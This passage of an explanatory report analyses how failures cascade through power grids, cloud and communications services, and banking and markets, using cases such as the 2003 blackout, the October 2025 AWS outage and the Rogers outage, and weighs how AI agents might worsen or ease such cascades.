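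The basic linear simulation would not reproduce the second line failure in the 2003 blackout. After the first line tripped, the second was at 88% of its limit, so the simulation would find no overload on it and leave it in service. To reproduce the blackout, a modeler would have to add trees that FirstEnergy had not trimmed, relays that respond to voltage, and operators who didn't know what was happening. The rising pace of failures does resemble the branching-process data. The first three major lines took 36 minutes to fail, while the final collapse took a few minutes.

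The alarm failure kept operators from responding when they might have stopped the cascade, though it did not itself overload any line. In a branching process, this means a higher propagation factor. An AI assistant that sorts alarms could do the same harm by going silent or by labeling a serious alarm as routine. A model limited to AI errors that switch equipment off would omit this case.

### Data centers that leave the grid together

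A grid can also become unstable when demand disappears. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center demand in northern Virginia left the grid during repeated faults on one 230-kilovolt line. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a lightning arrester failed, and automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, producing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

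Data centers switch to batteries or generators when voltage drops. Many systems return to the grid within moments, but controls at some of the data centers also counted the dips. A typical setting moves the whole site to backup power after three dips in a minute and keeps it there until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. The line's protection and the data centers' controls each worked as designed, but the controls counted each attempt to restore the line as another dip.

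Grid frequency rose only slightly, to 60.047 hertz, and operators lowered the high voltage by disconnecting equipment that supports voltage. But the backup power that protects data centers from grid disturbances had become an initial disturbance for the grid. This was a common-cause failure because many sites responded to the same voltage dips.

A larger event on July 22, 2026 also included a cascade. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, a mechanical failure took one line out of service and 2,970 MW of data-center demand disconnected. The loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect, 37% as much as in the first wave. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, but its operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

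NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted earlier losses of this kind. It had issued a first alert with recommendations in September 2025. In May 2026 it issued a more serious one, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), in which it asks the companies that plan and run the grid to take seven actions in areas such as modeling, commissioning and monitoring. *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the companies had to answer 33 questions but face no penalty for failing to act.

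Six days before the July 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. The proposed standards would cover computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

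NERC's first set of rules will not require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, and PJM does not expect such a rule until 2027. PJM (2026) wants its own version to take effect on January 16, 2027, and would give existing sites at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing loads and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

AI is driving much of the growth in this demand, but no AI system made a mistake in either event. The grid would respond in much the same way, though, if a software fault stopped the computing at the same sites. An analyst could therefore model a bad update to a shared AI service as both a loss of the service and a sudden drop in electricity demand.

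### AI tools for grid operators

AI might also stop cascades. In the three-line example, an AI agent would only have to work out that cutting 20 MW would relieve both surviving lines. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a harder version of this task, repairing a simulated grid after equipment is lost. Its language model plans the work and chooses tools, but a conventional program calculates the flows, and a separate check must pass before the agent reports a result. The agent fully repaired 17 of 39 cases (44%) and reduced the total number of limit violations by 52.3%.

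Even partial success could be valuable. If an agent prevented 44% of the further failures in the late stages of a cascade, the propagation factor would fall from 0.75 to 0.42, and the expected number of failures from one late-stage outage, including the outage itself, would fall from 4 to 1.7. Nobody has shown that the test score predicts how many failures an agent would prevent in a real cascade. The agent would have to keep up with a grid that changes every few seconds, rather than repair a fixed test case, and would sometimes have to persuade an operator to disconnect customers.

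*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that studies whether a new power plant or large customer can safely connect to the grid. The agent chose the right tool in 84% of 50 scenarios and passed 49 of 56 cases in a second test. Choosing the wrong tool about one time in six may be tolerable in a planning study, where engineers have weeks to check the work, but it is a serious weakness in an emergency.

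Biswas and Naeini's system predicts how large a cascade will become, which could help operators decide when a drastic cut in demand is worthwhile. Given the first four steps of simulated cascades, it scored 0.94 and 0.92 on two standard test grids, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they trained it on the smaller grid and tested it on the larger one, its accuracy was 72%, rising to 83% with a few examples from the larger grid. Its training cascades came from the linear simulation, so they did not include failures such as a line hitting a tree while carrying 44% of its limit.

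Grid-Mind's test used DeepSeek-V3, and Biswas and Naeini used a small Llama 3 model. Both are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so newer ones would probably score higher. But even a better model would have had no more reason to cut demand than FirstEnergy's operators did if it relied on the same stalled alarm software. To be useful in that situation, an agent would need a separate source of measurements and a way to notice when its usual data had stopped arriving.

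## How outages spread through communications and cloud services

Overloads spread failures through communications networks as they do through power grids, but in communications networks much of the extra load comes from users' software. When an online service stops responding, the programs that use it automatically resend their requests, and these repeated requests can keep the service down after engineers have fixed the original fault. Outages also spread through shared services that don't appear on any map of cables, such as those that check passwords.

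### The layers beneath a digital service

A card payment or a video call works only if several layers work at the same time.

| Layer | What it does | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical links | Cables and radio carry the data. | Data has to take another route, if one exists. |
| Routing | Routers choose a path for the data. | Data doesn't arrive, even if every cable is sound. |
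| Name lookup | The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. | Programs can't find servers that are still running. |
| Login | An identity service checks who is asking and what they may do. | Working services turn away legitimate users. |
| Cloud control systems | They start, configure and connect the servers that customers rent. | Running servers continue, but customers can't start new ones. |

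Rerouting often hides a failure in the lower layers until the alternatives run out. *SPARC* (2026) examines what happens when the sites serving internet users fail one after another. If the Amsterdam site fails, most of its users connect to London, Frankfurt or Paris instead, and three quarters of them gain no more than about 15 milliseconds of delay. That figure stays low until all three backup sites have also failed, then jumps to 107 milliseconds. An operator who watched only the delay would get little warning that the backups were disappearing.

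### Dependency graphs and false backups

An analyst can draw these needs as a dependency graph:

1. Start with one service, such as taking payments, and draw an arrow to everything it needs directly.
2. Do the same for each of those services, and continue down to things like the power supply.
3. Mark an arrow "hard" if the service stops without the thing it needs, and "soft" if it can carry on in a reduced form.
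4. Mark alternatives, such as two data centers that can each do the whole job.
5. Draw a second graph for restarting, because many services need more to start than to keep running.

The analyst then looks for anything that all the alternatives need. Suppose an online shop runs in two data centers, each of which is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both depend on the same login service, which is down 0.5% of the time, the shop is down for about 45 hours a year. Adding a third data center would reduce that by less than an hour.

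Companies often don't know about such links. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber prepared to switch off its less important services during emergencies. Uber has about 6,000 services, and about half of the requests among them go from a more important service to a less important one. Its engineers found 4,155 hard dependencies on services that they planned to switch off. They found 3,041 of these by monitoring live traffic and another 1,114 by analyzing the code, including some in code that rarely runs. An AI tool operated Uber's phone apps while other software blocked the less important services, and it found 23 more problems that would have affected customers. Uber had fixed over 4,000 of the dependencies by January 2026, when it had to move traffic out of one region for 17 hours. The availability of its core trip service stayed at 99.97%.

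Regional copies of a service can also share the data they read. In May 2025, Google added a feature to the software that checks requests to its cloud, and released it region by region. The faulty code first ran on June 12, when a policy change triggered it, according to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes. The new policy reached every region within seconds, so releasing the code in stages gave no protection. BTW Media's *One policy every region* adds that Google's public status page depended on the affected systems, which delayed the first notice by about an hour.

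A dependency graph can miss software shared by companies that are otherwise unconnected. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 hit many such companies at once because they ran the same software.

### Why an outage can outlast its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its cause has gone. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Callers that get no answer within two seconds try again, up to three times. If a fault stops the service for a minute, each request turns into four attempts, and demand can reach 3,200 a second.

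When the service restarts, it can complete 1,000 attempts a second, which would be enough for the 800 new requests arriving each second if every attempt answered a waiting caller. But old attempts have piled up in a queue. If more than 2,000 are waiting, each new one takes over two seconds to reach the front, and by then its caller has given up, so the service uses all its capacity on answers that nobody receives. Every request still fails, demand stays at 3,200 attempts a second, and the queue grows by 2,200 a second. The outage continues until someone intervenes or new requests fall below 250 a second.

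Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Callers wait five seconds and retry up to five times. The simulation tripled the normal load for ten minutes, then returned it to normal. The server recovered when its queue had room for only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it still had not recovered half an hour later. This is because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as the callers wait, while a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds.

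Retries multiply when several programs in a chain each make them. If a request passes through three callers in a row and each makes up to four attempts, the last service can receive 64 requests (4 × 4 × 4). Real increases are usually smaller. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services with a network fault affecting the last three. Their formula gave an upper limit of 10.3 times the normal load, but the load rose by only 34%, mainly because full queues dropped the excess. Retries still reduced the share of requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 41.5%.

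### Retry limits, load shedding and staged restarts

Retry limits reduce the extra demand. If the callers in the first example keep retries to 10% of new requests, demand can't exceed 880 a second, which leaves the service 120 a second to work through its backlog. Callers should also wait a random time before retrying so that they don't all return at once, but developers often omit this. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry settings in 23 popular Python projects. Only one used a random delay, and another 35 had no delay. Their search missed many retries, and one project supplied 23 of the settings, so these proportions are rough.

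Load shedding means refusing requests that a service can't answer in time. With a queue limit of 1,000, requests accepted by the example service wait at most a second. At first it accepts only 31% of attempts, but callers who succeed don't retry. If refusals take almost no work and every attempt has the same chance of acceptance, demand falls from 3,200 to about 1,990, then 1,490, 1,180 and 940, which is within capacity.

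A staged restart brings callers back in groups rather than all at once. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) quotes Google's admission that the software that failed in the June 2025 outage lacked random delays. As a result, the restarting programs in larger regions all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it.

### How common these failures are

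*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, though a few are uncertain because the reports lacked detail. It also describes one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and engineers ended most of them by reducing the load. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted three days.

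At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade were metastable. Companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents, so their reports can't be used to estimate the chance that an ordinary fault will become metastable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare overall but common among widely reported cloud outages. Like the largest blackouts, they may account for much of the total harm despite being rare.

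### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, an AWS outage in northern Virginia lasted 14 and a half hours, although engineers corrected the original fault after 2 hours and 37 minutes. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to software that updates the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

Two copies of the updating program interfered with each other. One, which was running unusually slowly, had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it acted, the second copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The second copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB's regional name with no addresses. The software could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

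| Service | Period of trouble (Pacific time) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 23:48–02:40 | Its DNS record was empty. |
| Starting new virtual servers | 23:48–13:50 | The software that manages the physical servers needed DynamoDB and later became overloaded. |
| Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | 23:51–14:15 | It needed DynamoDB, then lost some of its own servers. |
| Network load balancers, which share traffic among servers | 05:30–14:09 | New servers came into use before their network settings arrived. |

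Virtual servers that were already running stayed up. To start a new one, AWS's management software needs a current "lease" on the physical machine, which it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. Leases gradually expired during the DNS fault. When DynamoDB returned at 02:25, the software tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out, and each timeout created more work. This was a metastable failure, because the software still made no progress after the DNS record was corrected. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 04:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 05:28 all the leases were back.

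The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new servers. Those settings arrived late, so automatic health checks failed on servers that were otherwise working. The load balancers repeatedly removed these servers and put them back, much as the Virginia data centers' protective controls had disconnected working equipment. At 09:36, engineers switched off the automatic removal.

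The outage also exposed hidden dependencies. Some customers of Redshift, an AWS data service, couldn't log in anywhere in the world because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a system holding account data returned invalid responses that locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to keep working if that system didn't respond, but not if it responded incorrectly. Outside AWS, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*.

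A model that ended the outage when engineers corrected the DNS record would reproduce only 18% of its length.

### The Rogers outage of July 2022

On July 8, 2022, one change to router settings cut off more than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report by Xona Partners for the Canadian telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, describes the events. At 04:43, staff deleted a filter that limited the routing information reaching the company's core routers. The extra information exceeded what those routers could process, and they began failing within two minutes. Rogers had not set an overload limit on them, although the industry recommends one. Mobile and wired services shared the same core network, so both stopped.

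The change belonged to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its scoring algorithm lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded and rated this change as low risk. Staff therefore didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. The earlier successes were weak evidence that this change was safe, because those phases had made different changes.

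Engineers then had to rely on the failed network to repair it. Their remote access to the routers ran through the core, and most staff relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet. They took two hours to reach the network operations center, and Rogers began sending other companies' SIM cards to remote sites only after almost five hours. Engineers had no error logs from the failed routers at first, and Rogers had made several changes that night, so they spent the early hours investigating the wrong routers. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Services returned gradually until 07:00 the next day.

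Interac, which handles bank transfers and electronic payments in Canada, was among the Rogers customers that lost service. Many 911 calls also failed, partly because the mobile masts were still working while the core network was down, so phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another company's network. If the masts had shut down too, more phones would probably have switched. Some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G networks, and some newer phones switched by themselves. The public version of the report omits the share of calls that succeeded.

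Restarting went better because Rogers readmitted phones gradually, as it had learned to do after an outage in April 2021. This prevented a surge of phones all trying to register at once. Rogers later built a separate management network and gave critical staff backup phone service from other companies. Rogers confirmed that it had carried out all the recommended measures, according to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024).

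### When AI agents call the services

Retries can overload AI services too. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested software that runs language models. They sent calls at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, then returned to 60%. The calling program abandoned any attempt that took over two minutes and retried each call up to three times, so calls and retries together could reach 240% of capacity even after the surge.

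With retries on, in all three models tested, every call made in the 12 minutes after the surge was completed too late to be useful or not at all. One model was running at over 95% of capacity, but almost all of its work was for callers who had given up. Without retries, the same model recovered within nine minutes. All three models recovered from a smaller surge, to 150% of capacity, even with retries on.

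Canceling work for callers who had left did not restore service. A 10% retry limit restored it, but about half of the calls from the surge never got an answer. When each retry was attached to the work already under way, the system answered every call, though some answers were late. A queue limit of 100 also restored service. A limit of 338 restored it in only two of four runs, which is consistent with the queue arithmetic, since 338 is almost exactly what the system could clear in two minutes.

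The calling program followed a fixed rule, so the experiment measured how the AI service responds to retries, not how AI agents behave. An agent can read an error message and decide to wait, but it can also restart a whole task. If the agent tries a step three times, and its software library makes three attempts each time, one request becomes nine. Agents could plausibly worsen an outage this way, but this is a conjecture about their collective behavior.

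Tests of single decisions suggest that some AI agents retry requests in ways that risk repeating an action. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what agents do after a tool times out. Reusing the original request's key is safe because the service can then recognize a repeat. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled a second key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that retried without checking often repeated actions that had already succeeded, and that checking first reduced the problem. In infrastructure, such a repeat might mean a second payment or an unnecessary restart.

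### When AI agents make changes and repairs

An agent may also make changes faster than staff can observe the results. If a fault takes 30 minutes to appear, an engineer who makes one change an hour leaves at most one possible cause to check, while an agent that makes 20 an hour leaves about ten. Rogers had trouble finding the cause among far fewer changes. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, their account of the November 2026 outages, that AI is already adding urgent changes by finding flaws that companies race to patch.

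Frequent changes can be safe if automatic tests keep up. Uber tests about 8,000 software releases a week by blocking its less important services for five minutes. In 45 days, this test caught three releases that added a hard dependency on one of those services, or about one release in 17,000. Earlier checks had removed other faults, and the figure covers one kind of fault at one company, so it can't predict how often an AI agent's changes would cause an outage.

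An agent could also repeat the mistake that began the AWS outage by checking the state of a system, working on a plan for several minutes, and acting after the state has changed. A safer system would check the state again just before acting and reject any plan based on old information.

AI repair tools might diagnose faults faster than people, but they would add dependencies to the restart graph because they need a network, a login and a running model. During the AWS outage, engineers had to restore some of their own internal tools before they could continue. On November 11, 2026, OpenAI's customers could not start new workspace agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026). This is evidence that such a tool can be unavailable for almost ten hours, but not that the outage delayed anyone's repairs.

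At Uber, people decide whether to move traffic out of a region, because such moves are complex and costly. An operator that gives more of this work to AI could hold a drill in which staff must restore service without the AI or the company's own phones and network, and time how long they take.

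## How failures spread through banks, payments and markets

When a bank's computers fail, the bank still has its customers' money but can't move it, so a financial failure often begins as a delay. The delay becomes a loss if people who were counting on the money can't pay their own debts, have to sell assets quickly, or panic and withdraw their savings. Modelers usually treat late payments, defaults, forced sales and runs as separate channels, although in a crisis each tends to worsen the others.

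### Late payments

Banks send each other large payments through settlement systems, which central banks usually run. Most of these systems use gross settlement, in which each payment settles separately and in full. A bank needs enough cash in its settlement account to cover each payment, but not the whole day's total, because it can reuse the money that comes in.

Banks that use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones need less cash, but they depend on each other's timing. Suppose bank A has to pay B $10 million, B has to pay C $10 million, and C has to pay A $10 million. If their accounts are empty and each waits for money to arrive, no payment goes through, even though each bank is due to receive exactly what it owes. This is called payment gridlock. A $10 million loan to any one of them allows all three debts to be paid, and the borrower can repay it within minutes. Some settlement systems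 can also detect these circular debts and settle all the payments at once.

An outage at one bank can drain cash from banks that are working normally. Suppose a fault stops a large bank from sending payments but not from receiving them, and $2 billion an hour keeps arriving. If the other banks have $5 billion of spare cash between them, all of it will be stuck at the faulty bank after two and a half hours. The other banks can hold back their payments to that bank, but then its customers don't get money they expect.

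In November 1985, a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to buyers while the bank kept paying for incoming bonds. By the end of the day it was short of more than $20 billion, which the Federal Reserve lent it overnight. The bank still owned the bonds, so the fault cost it mainly the interest on the loan.

### Defaults and the Eisenberg–Noe rule

A bank defaults when it doesn't pay what it owes. Its creditors then have less money to pay their own debts. Because banks lend to each other in loops, nobody can work out what one bank can pay without knowing what the others will pay. In 2001, Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published a rule for solving all the payments together. Each bank pays everything it owes or, if it can't, everything it has, divided among its creditors in proportion to their claims:

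p_i = min(L_i, e_i + Σ_j π_ji p_j)

- p_i is the total that bank i pays.
- L_i is the total that it owes.
- e_i is the value of its assets other than claims on these banks.
- π_ji is the share of bank j's debts that j owes to bank i.

Suppose bank A owes B $60 million and C $40 million, B owes C $90 million, and C owes A $50 million. Their other assets are worth $60 million, $40 million and $10 million respectively, so all three can pay. Then A loses $40 million on bad loans. To find the payments, start by assuming that C pays A in full:

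1. A has its remaining $20 million plus $50 million from C. It owes $100 million, so it pays 70 cents on the dollar, which gives B $42 million and C $28 million.
2. B has $40 million plus $42 million from A. It owes $90 million, so it also defaults and pays C $82 million.
3. C has $10 million plus $28 million and $82 million, a total of $120 million. It can pay its $50 million in full, as assumed.

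A's bad loans therefore cause B to fail, even though B made no bad loans, but C survives. A and B each started with $10 million more than they owed, and both lose all of it. C loses $20 million of its $90 million surplus. The three losses add up to $40 million, the amount A lost on its loans, because the rule passes losses along without creating new ones.

Real bankruptcies create new losses through legal costs, delays and hurried sales. If each failure destroys a quarter of the failed bank's assets, A can pay only $52.5 million and B about $54 million, and the total loss rises from $40 million to about $75 million. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that defaults between banks are unlikely to explain real crises unless forced sales or runs also occur.

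Regulators can reduce default cascades by making banks hold more capital, the amount by which their assets exceed their debts, or by changing who lends to whom. *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk* (2016) compared the two approaches in simulations. The first imposed extra capital requirements on the largest banks. The second taxed each loan between banks according to the risk it added to the whole system, and borrowers chose the lender with the lowest combined cost of interest and tax. The tax almost eliminated the largest losses, while the capital requirements did not control systemic risk.

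### Forced sales

Banks and funds that have never lent to each other can still hurt each other if they own the same assets. Suppose some funds hold $100 billion of bonds and borrowed $90 billion to buy them. Their lenders allow them at most $10 of bonds for every $1 of their own money. If the price falls 1%, the funds lose $1 billion and have $9 billion of their own left. That supports only $90 billion of bonds, so they have to sell $9 billion worth.

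If those sales lower the price by another 0.5%, the funds lose another $450 million and have to sell about $4 billion more. Each round is smaller than the last, and total sales come to about $16 billion. If the same sales moved the price twice as far, the total would be about $37 billion. The size of a fire sale depends heavily on how many buyers are still in the market, because sales lower the price more when there are fewer buyers.

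AI could make buyers scarcer by leading more investors to sell at the same time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that traders using more capable language models behaved more alike. This helped prices reflect good information but did harm when all the traders received the same false information. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, likewise treat a shared model as a risk that remains no matter how many AI agents use it.

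### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the crash to a sale of $4.1 billion of futures contracts for a traditional fund manager. The program executing the sale aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Prices stopped falling when the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

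According to *The Global Financial Markets*, many practitioners preferred an alternative explanation by the data firm Nanex, which had analyzed the market records in much more detail. A simulation that starts with the $4.1 billion sale might therefore reproduce the crash through the wrong mechanism, as with models of the 2003 Italian blackout. *From latent risk to market collapse* puts less weight on any single trigger and describes several layers of defense failing at once, including circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading after a large price move.

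The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip that day because it required a 10% fall. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7%, with further ones at 13% and 20%. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day. Falls of 7% triggered market-wide halts on four days in March 2020. Regulators also introduced pauses for individual stocks, which they later replaced with price bands that block trades too far from recent prices.

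Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, report that circuit breakers reduce volatility once they trip. But they also cite evidence that prices become much more volatile near the threshold for a halt, which makes one more likely. They warn that badly designed rules could push trading into other countries. They wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole.

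Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes have so far done little lasting damage because prices recovered quickly and few institutions were involved. They worry that AI could speed up reactions in the rest of the financial system, so that a crash would spread beyond high-frequency traders. Funds like those in the bond example might then have to sell before prices recovered.

### Runs by people and by AI

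A run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. The bank's loans take years to be repaid, but its depositors can ask for their money back today. Depositors have good reason to withdraw first if they expect others to withdraw, but can safely leave their money in if they expect others to stay. Whether the bank survives can therefore depend on what its depositors expect each other to do, even if its loans are unchanged.

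Bank runs were already fast before AI agents managed deposits. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits, according to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026). Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) uses that day as a benchmark and suggests that AI could make a run on a larger bank even faster.

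*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank (ECB) bulletin, compared two types of AI in a simulated run on a mutual fund. Each simulated investor chose whether to keep its shares or redeem them for cash. In a weak enough economy, the fund failed whatever the investors did, and in a strong enough one, it could survive even if all of them redeemed. In between, its survival depended on how many redeemed.

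Some investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. All of these investors redeemed, even when the economy was strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that redeeming always pays $1, while staying pays $2 nine times out of ten and nothing when there is a default, for an average of $1.80. If the investor moves its estimate halfway toward each new result, one default cuts its estimate for staying from $1.80 to $0.90. Redeeming now looks better, and once the investor stops staying, it sees no new results that could correct its mistake. In the ECB game, this mistake left the investors worse off, because they all rushed to redeem from a fund that could have survived.

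The other investors were language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. They never redeemed when the economy was strong. When it was in the middle range, identical models with the same instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so their behavior was hard to anticipate. When each received its own imprecise hint about the economy, their predictions became more similar and they tended to act alike. The hints had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

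The experiment doesn't establish that language models are safe depositors. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* found substantial fragility in its simulations. Failures occurred with several families of language models, without any instruction to cause trouble. The rules of the game may therefore matter as much as the type of AI, and an agent-based model of a run would have to specify both. Neither study used real depositors' money.

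### When an outage becomes insolvency

Bad loans can make a bank insolvent by reducing the value of its assets below what it owes. An outage changes neither figure at first, but it can still endanger the wider financial system. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* attributes this danger to the system's structure and to how institutions and others behave during a disruption.

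Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, including $15 billion of cash, and owes $92 billion. After a long outage, worried customers start to withdraw their money. The bank pays the first $15 billion from cash, then has to sell loans and bonds. If buyers demand a 20% discount, raising $32 billion means selling assets worth $40 billion. The $8 billion loss wipes out the bank's capital, so it becomes insolvent once withdrawals exceed $47 billion. With a 10% discount, it would remain solvent until withdrawals exceeded $87 billion.

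A central bank can prevent these losses by lending against the assets so that the bank doesn't have to sell them. Central banks lend somewhat less than the assets are worth, and usually only to banks they believe are solvent. An outage that destroys or corrupts a bank's records is especially dangerous because the central bank may not be able to tell what the bank owns and owes.

Software can also make a firm insolvent directly, by sending money to the wrong people or making bad trades. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes and needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days. Central bank lending would not have reversed the loss, because Knight had lost the money outright. Knight's program was not AI, but an AI agent with permission to trade could make the same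 kind of error.

### A simulated attack on a shared AI vendor

Leytes, who works for the financial-crime software company NICE Actimize, modeled an outage that turns into insolvencies at many banks. The simulation has 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, and the largest vendor serves 194 of the banks. It starts with an attack on one vendor and repeats these steps for each simulated day:

1. Each compromised vendor has a 10% chance of passing the problem to any other vendor that shares a customer with it, and an 18% chance of recovering.
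2. Banks that use a compromised vendor may become impaired, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Once a bank's impairment reaches a threshold, it passes losses to the banks exposed to it.
4. A bank defaults if the losses it receives exceed a set share of its capital.

The results, averaged over 20 runs of each scenario, vary greatly with the starting point:

| Initial attack | Banks impaired at the peak | Average loss | Loss exceeded in 5% of runs |
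|---|---|---|---|
| One minor vendor | 12 | About $0 | About $0 |
| One mid-ranking vendor | 71 | $194 billion | $612 billion |
| One top vendor | 128 | $1,612 billion | $3,104 billion |
| One top vendor, with repairs taking twice as long | 152 | $2,342 billion | $4,774 billion |
| Two top vendors | 187 | $3,021 billion | $5,890 billion |

An attack on one top vendor caused an average loss of about 3% of the simulated banks' assets, or a quarter of their capital. Attacking ten minor vendors at once impaired only about 27 banks and caused almost no loss. Leytes concludes that the danger comes from concentration among vendors, not from their number.

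Losses also depended on the number of lending links between banks. Halving the links cut the 95th-percentile loss across runs by 22%, and adding 50% more raised it by 31%. More links can spread a small loss thinly enough for every bank to absorb it, but they also carry a large loss to more banks.

These results depend on two strong assumptions. One is that a compromise can spread between vendors just because they serve the same bank, though real vendors with a common customer may have no connection an attacker could use. In the model, each vendor shares a bank with 41 others on average, so one compromised vendor would infect about 23 others before recovering if none were already infected (0.10 × 41 / 0.18). In the simulations, an attack on one top vendor reached 43 of the 60 vendors at its peak.

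The other assumption is that an impaired bank causes credit losses before it fails to pay anyone. Under the Eisenberg–Noe rule, a bank with broken fraud-screening software but enough money still pays its debts in full, and its creditors lose nothing. Leytes's model therefore assumes the step from outage to financial loss instead of explaining it. Rerunning it without the spread between vendors, and with losses only when a bank fails to pay, would show how much of the $1.6 trillion comes from these assumptions.

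The model's deposit runs, by contrast, are very mild. In one test, each customer of a badly impaired bank had a 0.5% chance of withdrawing each day, which raised the loss exceeded in 5% of simulations by about 18%. The highest rate Leytes tested was 2% a day, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw about 25% of its deposits in a day. Some of the model's errors therefore raise its loss estimates and others lower them, and Leytes warns that none of the figures is a forecast for a real institution. The comparison between top and minor vendors is more useful than the dollar amounts.

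### Warnings, backstops and human intervention

Official assessments differ partly because they cover different dangers. Cecchetti and colleagues, who looked mainly at how financial firms use AI, concluded in December 2025 that existing policy tools were "likely sufficient" if regulators recalibrated them. They recommend adjusting capital and cash requirements, strengthening circuit breakers, and preparing central banks to lend faster and to more kinds of institutions. They say further advances in AI might require an entirely new approach.

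The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026) is more pessimistic, finding no fully effective framework for dealing with AI-aided attacks. Financial stability has relied on successful attacks being rare and seldom overlapping, but AI makes them cheaper and easier to coordinate. The ESRB also warned that rushed security fixes could cause outages. Four months later, people suspected such fixes of causing several outages, including Chase's.

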